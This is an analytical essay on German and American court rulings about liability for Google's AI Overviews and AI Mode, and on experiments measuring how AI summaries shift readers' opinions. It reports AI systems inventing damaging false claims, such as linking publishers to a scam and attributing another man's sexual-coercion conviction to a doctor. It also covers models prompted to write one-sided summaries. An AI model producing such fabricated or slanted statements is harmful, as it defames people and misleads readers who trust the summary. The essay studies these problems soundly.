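German courts already hold that a newspaper can be liable for a headline that makes a complete claim, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. Courts have extended this rule to the short teasers on news sites and apps. According to LG München I, a Google AI Overview is equally self-contained and gives readers no reason to look further. The judges also pointed out that Google was undermining its own product, since Overviews would save people very little time if everybody knew they were unreliable and checked every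 link.

Pew's browsing data support the court, since people hardly ever opened the links in a summary. The judges relied on what an ordinary reader would have reason to do, without citing any data on how readers behave.

The judges left open whether Google is liable for an Overview from the moment it appears, as a newspaper is for what it prints. One would expect so if the Overview is Google's own statement, but the judges wrote that it might be worth considering a duty to check only after someone has pointed out a possible violation. They didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. They did reject the other requirement of the rule for search engines, that the violation be obvious.

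If Google's duty starts with a complaint, it has to investigate each complaint. Liability from the moment a claim first appears would expose Google to a court order and legal costs over any damaging false claim in an Overview, including claims it hasn't heard about. Google would then have to check the text before showing it, or stop answering certain questions.

### Complaints from real customers

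Only part of the Overview came from a mix-up. Google presented reviews in which customers complained of poor service and of paying for subscriptions they hadn't received. Reviews like these may well be the source of some of the Overview's claims, for example that the company didn't unlock digital content after payment and couldn't be reached by phone.

The court banned these claims too. They were damaging enough that Google had to show they were true, and it could not do so with reviews by unknown people. Google also could not defend itself by saying it had merely linked to the reviews, because it had based its own statements on them, and the reviews did not contain those statements in that form.

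The judges gave most weight to the claims that had no source, but their ruling also covers claims that may have had one. A provider can therefore be liable for a summary that is faithful to its sources, if the sources are wrong or nobody can show that they are right. This comes close to the view that any rewording makes a provider responsible. It also goes further than the judges' own argument about checking, because Google would have lost even though comparing the Overview with the reviews would have turned up support for some of these claims.

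This could matter a great deal to shops that summarise reviews. "The battery fails within months" is a claim about the product, while "eight of 20 buyers complained about the battery" reports what buyers wrote, which anyone with access to the reviews can verify. The Munich judges didn't discuss whether attributing the complaints to customers would have changed the outcome for Google, so it is unclear how much protection careful wording gives.

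The publishers lost on two points. The first was a claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. This isn't especially damaging to a business, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and they hadn't. The second, that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means, appeared in neither Overview and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw. German courts ban an implied claim only if it is factual and readers can't avoid inferring it, because otherwise speakers would have to foresee and rule out every possible inference. Courts will therefore often not ban a summary that misleads through omission or emphasis, even if they treat it as the provider's own text.

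The judges held Google responsible for the statement as its own, but gave Google only part of the protection a speaker normally has. They classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. However, they gave this opinion less weight than a person's, partly because it rested on a false connection and partly because an algorithm had produced it and nobody at Google had come to believe it.

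### Perfume imitations in Berlin

LG Berlin II (2026), decided on 1 June, concerns *Duftzwillinge* ("scent twins"), cheap perfumes that imitate the smell of well-known brands. When someone asked for scent twins of a particular perfume, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode explained the term, listed companies that sell imitations and linked to their websites. In some cases, advertisements for the original and for imitations appeared above the Overview. A company that distributes the branded perfumes asked the court to stop Google from using the brand names in this way. It argued, much as the publishers had, that Google was creating its own new content and controlled the algorithms behind it.

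Under European trade mark law, a company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark itself. It must have some control over the use, and the mark must form part of its own commercial communication. The European Court of Justice held in 2010 that Google doesn't use a trade mark when it lets advertisers buy the mark as a search keyword. In 2022 it held that an online marketplace can be using a mark if shoppers might think the marketplace itself is selling the product.

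On this basis the Berlin judges gave three reasons. First, a reasonably attentive user recognises the AI text as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to write content of its own. The links, snippets and preview images make this clear, and the judges thought it would be clear even if the text didn't refer to its sources. Second, Google doesn't steer what the text says, which depends on what other people have published and how well that material fits the question. Third, hardly anyone would think Google has a business connection with every perfume its search function mentions. The judges saw no sign that Google favoured its advertisers' websites.

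The distributor also made a claim under competition law. It failed because Google doesn't sell perfume, gets nothing for mentioning the imitations and helps their makers only incidentally.

### How far the two judgments conflict

A court could accept everything in the Munich judgment and still dismiss the perfume case, because the two claims required different proof. To get an injunction in Munich, the publishers had to show that a damaging statement was attributable to Google and that it harmed them unlawfully. The perfume distributor had to show that Google was using the distributor's brands in Google's own marketing, which is a much narrower question. A newspaper article that compares a famous perfume with its imitations is clearly the newspaper's own text, but the newspaper isn't using the brand to sell anything.

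The facts also differed. The distributor objected to its brand names appearing in the AI text, whatever the source, and nobody argued that Google had made up the comparisons. The distributor also said expressly that it wasn't complaining about Google's failure to act once it knew of other people's infringements. The Berlin judges therefore didn't have to consider a statement that appeared in none of the sources, or a company that ignored complaints.

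Even so, the reasoning in the two judgments is hard to reconcile. Besides saying that Google wasn't marketing perfume, LG Berlin II held that Google doesn't present the text as its own content or visibly take responsibility for it. That is almost word for word the test German courts use to decide whether a website has adopted someone else's statement. The Munich judges started from the same test and reached the opposite answer. The Berlin judgment doesn't mention the Munich one, which was issued four days earlier.

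The courts also described Google's control differently. The Munich judges wrote that only Google influences the algorithms, while the Berlin judges wrote that Google has no decisive influence on the result. Both can be right, since Google designs the system but nobody there decides what it will output about a given perfume or publisher. Control over the design seems more relevant to faithfulness, because it determines how often the system mixes up companies and whether anything checks the text before a user sees it.

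Google's own software finds and ranks the pages the answer draws on, so the Berlin court's statement that Google has no influence on the choice of sources is hard to accept as it stands. The judges may have meant only that Google doesn't favour particular companies, which was the point in dispute.

The assumption about users is more reasonable, at least for most of the text. People who think an Overview summarises what websites contain are right about roughly nine claims in ten, according to the audit by Xu and colleagues. But someone who believes she is reading a summary of other people's pages will also believe that those pages linked the publishers to a scam. When they did not, the impression that Google is only relaying their content makes the false claim more convincing.

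The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) treats both cases as raising essentially the same legal question of when a platform has to treat AI output as its own statement. That is true of the reasoning, but it exaggerates the disagreement, because no court has yet had to decide both issues on the same facts. If the publishers had sued in Berlin, the judges would have had to explain whose content the false link was, and they could hardly have attributed it to the law firm that never mentioned the publishers.

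### A doctor in Aachen and the pending appeal

On 28 August 2026 a colleague alerted a doctor to false claims about him in Google's AI Mode. The doctor had been a professor and head of department at a German university hospital until that summer. If somebody searched for his name and the German word for a suspension from duties, AI Mode generated an answer saying that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and accepted a six-figure severance payment. These events concerned another man who had held a senior post at the same hospital. The newspaper articles that Google linked to did not name the doctor (Schebitz, 2026, *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*).

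He wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter on 15 September had no effect either. On 24 September the regional court in Aachen banned three versions of the text (order 8 O 268/26). The judges relied expressly on the Munich judgment, as Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. An AI search makes new statements by evaluating and linking other people's content, and the provider can compare those statements with the sources. The Aachen court also stressed that Google had known of the problem and actively refused to act, so this case too leaves open whether Google would have been liable before the first complaint.

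The judges added that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. But language models often change their answers when contradicted, so a man who really had been convicted might get the same result by denying it. Reading the linked articles would have been more reliable, since they didn't name the doctor. The judges had better evidence than either, because the doctor had given a sworn statement and they happened to know that the criminal case had been against someone else.

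The Aachen order extends the Munich reasoning from Overviews to AI Mode, and from companies to a private person. But it carries limited weight as precedent. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* notes that the judges issued it without hearing Google, so nobody presented the arguments that had succeeded in Berlin. Under German procedure, Google can still object and get a hearing.

All three decisions came from first-instance courts in proceedings for urgent relief and don't bind other courts. Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich judgment, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). An appeal court could uphold the ban on the narrower ground that no page contained the false link, and drop the part about reworded reviews.

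A false summary can harm interests other than reputation. In an earlier case in Frankfurt, a group of doctors objected to an Overview that wrongly described an operation they perform. They relied on competition law and said they were losing visitors because of the Overview. Their application failed, but heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the judgment contains encouraging signs for companies that depend on search traffic. Such a claim doesn't need a named victim, so it could cover false statements about a treatment or a type of product, which reputation law mostly doesn't cover.

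### Digesting and translating in American law

In the United States, Google would first rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". This protection is stronger than the German rule for search engines because a service generally keeps it even after someone complains.

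Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone who is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Several people can be responsible for the same sentence, so Google loses its Section 230 protection for a sentence in an AI Overview if it helped to develop that sentence in the statute's sense.

Another part of the statute looks as if Congress had foreseen AI summaries. Under Section 230(f)(4), the protected services include those whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or "transmit, receive, display, forward, cache, search, subset, organize, reorganize, or translate content". To digest a text is to summarise it, so the list puts summary and translation beside searching and forwarding, which are plainly the work of an intermediary.

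On one reading, a service can digest content without losing its protection, because Congress listed digesting among the functions of a protected service. Digesting or translating a text requires choosing new words, so on this reading new wording alone doesn't make the service the author.

On the opposing reading, the list defines which companies can claim protection, not which statements they can claim it for. A newspaper's website is a protected service when readers post comments on it, but the newspaper is still liable for its own articles. Similarly, Google might qualify as a service that digests content and still be responsible for any sentence its model wrote. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who co-wrote the law, said in 2023 that it doesn't cover generative AI. But courts tend to give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote, and neither man could have had language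 models in mind in 1996.

### Who made the statement unlawful?

The leading American test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2008. The website, which matched people with flatmates, required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter its listings. The court held that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". It found that the site had done this by requiring answers to those questions, but not by providing a box where people could write whatever they liked.

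In the judges' example, an editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message or shortens it keeps the protection, but loses it by removing the word "not" from a message saying that someone did *not* steal an artwork, because the deletion makes the message libellous. The test is therefore whether the change created the harm, not how much the editor changed. By this standard, Apple's "Netanyahu arrested" is a material contribution even though the summary only left out the warrant, while a complete rewording of a libel might not be one.

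Later courts protected a good deal of automatic processing. Yelp averages its users' star ratings of a business, and in *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016) an appeals court treated the average as the users' information. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), dishonest locksmiths had put vague or false locations on their websites, and map software converted these into pins at exact points. Nobody had specified those points, but the court regarded the pins as a neutral translation of what the locksmiths had supplied.

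*O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) is closer still to the cases in Munich and Aachen. Colin O'Kroley found that a Google result for his name contained the phrase "indecency with a minor". The linked page listed court cases, and his, which had nothing to do with indecency, came right after one that did. Google's snippet joined the end of that entry to the start of his. The court held that Section 230 protected Google, even though Google had left the result up after O'Kroley complained. Yet someone who read only the snippet could easily have formed the same false belief as someone who read the doctor's name in AI Mode.

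O'Kroley's snippet consisted of words from the page in their original order, but the Overview about the publishers contained a sentence that no person had written, and its unlawful part, the link to the scam, came from the model. This difference weakens the argument one could make that AI Overviews are like snippets because the software treats all pages alike, has no aim of harming anybody, and uses other people's material.

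Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the issue in February 2023, at the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of a student killed by terrorists in Paris was suing over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Gorsuch suggested that an AI that writes poetry or polemics produces something that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that Section 230 doesn't protect it. He offered this as an assumption while asking about recommendations, and the Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230, though people often quote the remark as a sign that AI companies will lose. His examples were poetry and polemics. Summarizing is a form of digesting, which he listed among the activities the law does cover, so the remark could even help a company whose summaries stay close to their sources.

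The most plausible approach is to judge the output sentence by sentence, as *Roommates.com* implies. The table compares this approach with the reasoning in Munich, as each would apply to a false and damaging claim.

| What the reader sees | Munich | Material contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A snippet with the false claim, copied from a web page | Under the rule for search engines, the provider must act after notice of an obvious violation | Protected |
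| A faithful rewording of the false claim, presented as fact | Provider's own statement, judging by the treatment of the reviews | Probably protected, because the page supplied the falsehood |
| A false claim that no page makes | Provider's own statement | Probably not protected, because the model supplied the falsehood |

Both approaches would treat a claim without a source as the provider's own. They differ on faithful rewordings. Under the American test, a reworded claim would still belong to whoever made it first, whereas the Munich court asks who is making it now. In effect, American law would require providers to represent their sources faithfully, and German law, if other courts follow Munich, would also require what they say to be factually accurate.

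The American version is hard to apply in practice because someone has to find out where the false element came from, and the pages cited under an answer may not be the ones that shaped it. If a model generated a false claim from its training and the system then found a blog containing the same claim, Google could point to the blog as the origin. A plaintiff would need access to the system to show otherwise.

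In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the platform's video recommendations were its own speech, although users had made all the videos. If this is right, a provider could be responsible for what its system selects, even if the system doesn't change a word. Other courts have continued to protect recommendations, as one did in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025).

### What a plaintiff still has to prove

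By the end of 2025 no federal appeals court had decided whether Section 230 protects text that a language model writes. An AI company can win without that protection, as OpenAI did in a Georgia state court in May 2025 (*Walters v. OpenAI*). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the group. The real suit didn't involve Walters or any embezzlement.

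The judge ruled for OpenAI for several reasons. ChatGPT had first answered that it couldn't open the link, and OpenAI warned users that its output could be wrong, so a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the claim as fact. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and never published it. Walters couldn't show that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone that it knew the claim was false, and he had suffered no loss.

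This is almost the reverse of how the Munich judges dealt with Google's argument about links. The settings differ, since the journalist was testing a chatbot that had just displayed a warning about its limits, while an Overview appears unasked above the search results with nothing to make readers suspicious. A more basic difference is that the publishers sought an order to stop, which in Germany doesn't require fault, while Walters sought damages, which in American law require at least negligence. Negligence over a single sentence is hard to prove when nobody at the company had seen it.

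*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may be a better test. Wolf River, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in 2025 over an Overview's statement that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. According to Wolf River's complaint, the pages Google cited didn't report any suit against it, and customers cancelled contracts after reading that there was one. The company asked for at least $110 million.

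Wolf River's case avoids most of the weaknesses in Walters'. The claim appeared in public search results, people apparently believed it, and Wolf River can point to lost sales. Under the material contribution test, Google would need to show that the allegation came from somewhere other than its own model. If it can't, *O'Kroley* is its best precedent, and a court would have to decide whether a fluent false sentence is comparable to a badly cut snippet. Wolf River would still have to prove fault. Complaints could matter to that question in the United States much as they did in Aachen, because a company that leaves a sentence up after learning it is false can't easily claim it was careful.

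### When the EU requires a mark

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. It exempts systems that assist with standard editing and those that "do not substantially alter the input data" or its "semantics". This exemption is one of the few attempts in legislation to define how much a machine may change its input before the result counts as the machine's.

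A spelling checker clearly falls under the exception, but translation is harder to classify. It replaces every word, which alters the input a great deal, though a good translation keeps the meaning. Translation therefore needs a mark if the exception requires a system to leave both the text and its meaning largely intact, but not if preserving the meaning is enough. A summary that cuts an article to a tenth of its length also changes the input substantially, even if every sentence is faithful.

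The exception fits answers written from web pages even less well. It refers to input that the deployer supplies, meaning the person or organisation using the system. Someone who asks whether Mill Lane library is open in July supplies only the question, and the system finds the pages itself. The answer can hardly be called a lightly edited version of the question.

Under the same article, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated or altered it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A news site can therefore publish an AI summary without a label if its editor checks the summary and takes editorial responsibility for it. Under this rule, a publisher can choose to take on responsibility, whereas the courts in Munich and Aachen imposed it on a company that had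 tried to decline it.

Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't determine who is liable for a false summary. LG München I held that the Act doesn't displace German law on reputation, and used it only to confirm that Google is the AI's provider. A system could comply with Article 50 by marking every sentence it writes and still attribute one man's conviction to another.

Under the EU's 2024 timetable, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks. The following month it published the first draft of a voluntary code of practice for complying, which distinguished content fully generated by AI from content that AI had only helped to make. That distinction is easy to apply to a poem written on request or an email with corrected commas. It is harder to apply to an Overview, because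 the wording is fully generated but the facts, when the system works properly, come from other people.

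## Do AI summaries change what readers believe?

The judges in Munich assumed that people who read a false AI Overview may well believe it. Researchers have tested how much AI summaries influence readers, usually by giving some people a summary and others something else, then comparing the two groups' views. Most of the shifts they found were small. In several experiments the researchers had told the model to take a side, so those results may overstate the effect of an ordinary summary.

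### A one-sided summary on a balanced page

The largest experiment on attitudes is the one with mock search pages described in the first section. Yiwei Xu and colleagues recruited 2,004 American adults for it in April 2025. Each person saw a page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each topic had a fixed set of 12 results shown in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Of the participants, 396 saw only the results. The rest also saw a summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written the summaries from the results, under instructions to highlight only the benefits or only the harms. The favourable summary for raw milk covered digestion, allergies, immunity and nutrition, but left out the salmonella and bird flu mentioned in the results.

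People then rated the topic, such as drinking raw milk, on three six-point scales: bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. The average rating was 3.43 without a summary, 3.81 after a summary of benefits and 3.05 after a summary of harms. The two groups given summaries saw the same 12 results, but their average ratings differed by about three-quarters of a point.

Other experiments use other scales. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ from each other. The result is called Cohen's *d*:

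d = (mean with the summary − mean without it) / standard deviation

After adjusting for topic, familiarity and trust in AI, Xu and colleagues found shifts of 0.375 points for benefits and −0.398 for harms. The standard deviation was about 1.5, so *d* is 0.25 and −0.27. If the ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the person who saw the favourable summary gives the higher rating is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. That chance is 57% for a *d* of 0.25, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

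According to Xu and colleagues, the summaries contained no information that wasn't already on the page. If so, the shift came from which facts the summaries repeated and how they worded them. The wording was firmer in places. For example, a headline's claim that bacteria in raw milk "may ease" lactose intolerance became "can help" in the summary. Time spent on the page didn't differ significantly between the groups.

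The summaries had weaker effects on what people planned to do and on the policies they supported. Summaries of harms shifted both, with a *d* of −0.21 for plans and −0.23 for policy. Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either (0.09 and 0.04). The researchers nevertheless count both predictions as confirmed, because they tested benefits and harms together. The policy question was about support for restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk. One would expect support to rise after a summary of harms, but the score fell, presumably because the researchers reversed the scale.

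Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top changed attitudes slightly, though the effect was statistically clear only for harms. It made no difference to plans or views on policy. The favourable summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI. But participants rated their knowledge and trust after seeing the page, and a confident summary may make a topic feel more familiar.

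### History from GPT-4o and from Wikipedia

The best evidence about ordinary AI text comes from Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies. One group read Wikipedia's accounts, lightly edited for length. A second read GPT-4o's default versions, for which the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. The other two read versions with a liberal or a conservative slant, which the researchers produced by first giving GPT-4o survey answers typical of that outlook.

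Afterwards participants gave their views on questions such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average score was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default version, 3.67 after the liberal one and 3.36 after the conservative one.

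The default version's effect is a *d* of 0.14, which means a random reader of GPT-4o's text would give more liberal answers than a random reader of Wikipedia 54% of the time. With roughly 480 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.27, so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as that of the deliberately liberal text.

When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default version had no significant effect on any group. Small effects are hard to detect in small groups, but a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no effect. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, because a text that moves none of the three groups can hardly move the average. The liberal version moved all three groups by about the same amount, while the conservative version mainly moved conservatives.

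Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline for measuring slant, and GPT-4o seems to have written from its training, without the Wikipedia articles to work from. The experiment therefore shows what may happen when people use a chatbot instead of an encyclopedia, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o distorted a source. Relative to the default version, the conservative instructions moved readers by 0.21 points and the liberal ones by only 0.10.

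Both events involved left-wing movements, which could matter. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accounts of other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black riots, also tended to have a liberal framing, but they didn't test those accounts on readers.

*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Karell had half expected to find no effect. Karell called the effects modest and thought they probably depended on the events being obscure, since most people already have firm views about events like the attacks of 11 September 2001. That limit on the finding is perhaps not very reassuring, because people mostly look up things they don't know much about.

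### Readers who learned more

Participants also learned more from GPT-4o than from Wikipedia. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the same experiment, with the same events, four versions and number of people. After each text, participants answered three factual questions. Readers of the default GPT-4o version got more right than Wikipedia readers, with a *d* of 0.48, so a random GPT-4o reader would outscore a random Wikipedia reader about 63% of the time. An earlier study of 193 people, which compared ChatGPT's account of the Seattle strike with a blog post by experts at the University of Washington, also found a *d* of 0.48.

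The benefit was similar across levels of income, education and digital skills, and was uncertain only for Black participants, of whom there were just 115. Telling people that AI had written the text made no difference. People also learned more facts from the politically slanted versions than from Wikipedia. So a text can teach readers more facts while shifting their politics, and a test of factual recall would not detect the shift.

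It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from AI writing in general. In the smaller study, the researchers gave ChatGPT the five test questions with their answers and told it to cover them, whereas the experts had written their post without knowing there would be a test. The larger study was fairer because readers could answer its questions from any of the four versions. ChatGPT wrote the questions, and the researchers picked three for each event. But GPT-4o had written three of the four versions, and ChatGPT may have favoured facts that were prominent in those three.

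Karell and colleagues think the AI texts did better mainly because they were clearer. The AI texts had shorter sentences than Wikipedia's and scored as easier to read. A good human editor could presumably get some of the same benefit.

### Summaries of other people's arguments

AI summaries on social media often describe a discussion, and readers may be influenced by what other people seem to think. Govers and colleagues tested this with 144 people, who read simulated threads with either an AI summary of the arguments or a percentage breakdown of who agreed and disagreed. The percentages pushed readers towards the majority more than the comments alone did. But in polarised threads, the written summaries made the debate look more balanced than it was, and people changed their minds less.

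In that second result, readers kept closer to their original opinions, but if the comments alone would have persuaded them, the summary reduced the comments' influence. Whether that helps or harms readers depends on the thread. A summary may protect them if it makes a mob look less unanimous, but it leaves them worse informed if it makes a well-supported view look contested.

The researchers deliberately made the threads one-sided but apparently didn't manipulate the summaries, so the false balance probably came from how the model ordinarily summarises arguments. The threads were artificial, though. GPT-4.5 wrote the comments for all six, in either a civil or a toxic tone, and every participant had the same fixed time to read them. The published abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so their size can't be compared with that of the other effects.

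In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which people could also post comments. Those who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, which were not systematically more toxic or negative. They also participated less, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary. This is evidence that a summary influences which points people bring up. But people may have repeated its points to disagree with them, and the reported results don't include any change in belief.

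Govers and colleagues found that summaries had no significant effect on people's willingness to engage, whereas Heseltine and colleagues found that people engaged less. The results may differ because people don't notice the effect on themselves. Someone who feels she has got the gist may still say she is willing to comment, and then not do it.

### A slanted rewrite that readers didn't notice

In August 2025, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, had AI models write four versions of an article about local officials preparing for less disaster aid from the US government. To vary the framing separately from the tone, they made two versions neutral and two emotional. In each pair, one version gave at least two perspectives and the other gave only one. Each of the four had 45 readers, and another 45 read the original.

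The table shows how biased people thought the article was, from 1 to 7. The original scored 5.00.

| Tone | Balanced framing | One-sided framing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.80 | 5.02 |
| Emotional | 5.36 | 5.16 |

Leaving out one side raised the score by only 0.22 points when the tone was neutral and lowered it when the tone was emotional. Neither difference was significant. Trust in the article and perceived imbalance between the arguments also hardly varied. Tone did affect how people felt. Disgust rose from 2.62 on a five-point scale for the original to 3.36 for the emotional versions.

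This null result is weak evidence that framing is harmless, because the experiment was too small. Khatiwada and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a *d* of about 0.5. If the true effect were 0.25, as for the search summaries about benefits, a comparison of two groups of 90 people would detect it only about 40% of the time.

The ratings look doubtful. People rated the original high on both bias (5.00) and trustworthiness (5.38), which suggests that some of them chose high numbers for everything. The researchers kept all the ratings, even though they rejected 115 of the 225 sets of written answers for being copied, off topic, too short or evidently written by AI.

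The questions were also about the article, not about whether readers' views on disaster aid had changed. Readers who don't notice that one side is missing may be easier to persuade than those who do, so low bias ratings don't imply a small effect on belief.

According to the abstract, telling people about the AI's involvement modestly improved trust, but in the results, trust fell by 0.26 points. By then participants had also read the original article, so seeing what the AI had changed could have caused the fall.

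### Slanted on purpose or ordinary output?

The table shows the measurable shifts in opinion on a common scale. The last column gives the chance that a random reader of the AI text leans further in the stated direction than a random person from the comparison group.

| AI text | Compared with | Slanted on purpose? | Size of *d* | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search summary of benefits | The same results without a summary | Yes | 0.25 | 57% |
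| Search summary of harms | The same results without a summary | Yes | 0.27 | 58% |
| History with a liberal slant | Wikipedia | Yes | 0.28 | 58% |
| History with a conservative slant | Wikipedia | Yes | 0.13 | 54% |
| History, default version | Wikipedia | No | 0.14 | 54% |

Only the last row shows the effect of a model that wasn't told to take a side. That effect is about half the size of the three largest, and the evidence for it comes from two events and one model that is now several generations old. The purchase experiment with product reviews doesn't add to this evidence, because its researchers chose summaries that had turned a review positive.

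Even on a common scale, the effects aren't fully comparable. A *d* of 0.25 is a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a larger change of opinion where people disagree widely than where they mostly agree. The comparison groups also differ. The search summaries were added to 12 results that everyone saw, while the history texts replaced Wikipedia.

As a share of the full scale, the search summaries moved people by about 8%, and GPT-4o's default history moved them by 2.5%. In an experiment described by Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, messages written to persuade shifted the views of over 1,500 Americans on public policies by almost 10 percentage points. The effect of a deliberately one-sided summary is thus fairly close to that of open advocacy, while the effect of an ordinary summary is much smaller.

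In that experiment, labels saying that AI had written a message did not change its effect, although most people believed them. Labels did not change factual recall either. The marks that EU law requires may therefore tell people where a text came from without changing how much it sways them.

How slanted ordinary summaries are is a separate question. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examines 41,331 summaries that Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet produced from articles by 15 American news outlets, five each from the left, the centre and the right. The summaries were broadly accurate, less politically biased than the articles, and toned down negative emotion. This fits the earlier finding that models changed opinions in reviews to neutral more often than to positive.

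If that holds generally, someone who reads the browser's summary of a partisan article may end up with less partisan views than someone who reads the article. That would be an influence too, and the article's author might well object to it. But the study measured only the texts, not readers, so the effect on belief is a guess.

### Minutes after reading

Participants gave all the opinions in the table shortly after reading. The median participant finished the whole search experiment in four and a half minutes. Nobody checked a week later whether the shift had lasted.

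This matters because people meet AI summaries repeatedly. Suppose someone reads one summary a week on the same subject, each pushes her view by 0.1 points in the same direction, and a share *r* of the total shift survives from one week to the next. The shift just after reading then settles at

0.1 / (1 − r)

If none of a summary's effect lasts the week, the total shift never exceeds 0.1 points. If half lasts, the total approaches 0.2 points, and if nine-tenths lasts, it approaches one point, the distance from moderate to somewhat liberal on the history experiment's scale. The published result is compatible with all three. Real summaries won't all push the same way, and the tenth probably has less effect than the first, so the larger totals are unlikely. Dolan reports Karell as saying that the effects might accumulate but that only further research could tell.

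Asking people for their opinions right after they read a text has another drawback. Someone who has just read about four harms of raw milk will have them in mind when asked about raw milk, and her answer may reflect that more than a settled change of view. Some participants will also guess what the researchers are looking for. The weaker effects on plans in the search experiment may mean that part of the shift in attitudes was superficial, since people have to consider a little more when they think about what they will actually drink.

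The experimental settings probably exaggerate the effect in some ways and understate it in others. Participants were paid to look at the page, so they may have read the summary more carefully than someone glancing at Google would. They also couldn't click on the search results to correct a one-sided summary, though few people do that in practice. On the other hand, they hadn't asked the question themselves, and a person who wants to know whether raw milk is safe for her child has more reason to act on the answer than someone earning a dollar for a survey.

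Field experiments avoid most of these problems, but so far they have measured behaviour rather than belief. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a trial at the *Washington Post* in October and November 2024, in which 10,922 readers saw an AI answer above the newspaper's own search results and 26,639 did not. It reports that the answers made the articles readers went on to read more diverse overall, while also increasing how much they read in common. This is some evidence against the fear that AI answers shut people off from each other.

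In the click study discussed earlier, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a browser extension to remove AI Overviews from the Google results of randomly chosen users. They report in ProMarket that over 1,000 people installed it in early 2026 and were followed for two weeks. The same method could measure how ordinary summaries affect beliefs on questions people choose themselves, if the researchers also asked participants what they thought about those topics at the end of the two weeks and again a month later.

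## How much of a changed belief can be attributed to the system?

Someone reads an AI answer about raw milk and decides to try some. The system may have persuaded her, but so may the people who wrote its sources, and she might have decided the same after reading those sources herself. Measuring the system's contribution requires comparing what she believes now with what she would have believed if the system had done something else. It could have shown her nothing, all of its sources, or only some passages from them, and each comparison can give a different answer.

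### Four groups of readers

Suppose eight web pages discuss the closure of Mill Lane library, and an AI system writes an answer from them. Researchers divide people at random into four groups, then ask everyone to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree that the council was right to close the library. The averages in this table are invented.

| Group | What people read | Average |
|---|---|---|
| N | Nothing | 50 |
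| F | The eight pages in full | 54 |
| E | The passages the system chose, word for word | 59 |
| T | The system's own text | 61 |

People who read the system's text ended up 11 points higher than people who read nothing. This difference has three parts:

T − N = (F − N) + (E − F) + (T − E)

11 = 4 + 5 + 2

The equation holds for any four averages because F and E cancel out. F − N is the *source effect*, which the pages would have had on someone who read all of them. E − F is the *selection effect*. Here it is 5 points, perhaps because the system chose passages about the savings and left out Councillor Brook's objection. T − E is the *wording effect*, which covers everything that changes between the passages and the answer, including lost hedges and claims added from the model's training. So the system accounts for 7 of the 11 points, 5 from selection and 2 from wording.

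The parts can have opposite signs. If the full pages had moved people to 70 and the other averages were the same, the source effect would be 20, the selection effect −11 and the wording effect 2. The total would still be 11, but the system would have weakened the case its sources made. Saying that the sources caused 182% of the change would make little sense, so it is better to report points than percentages.

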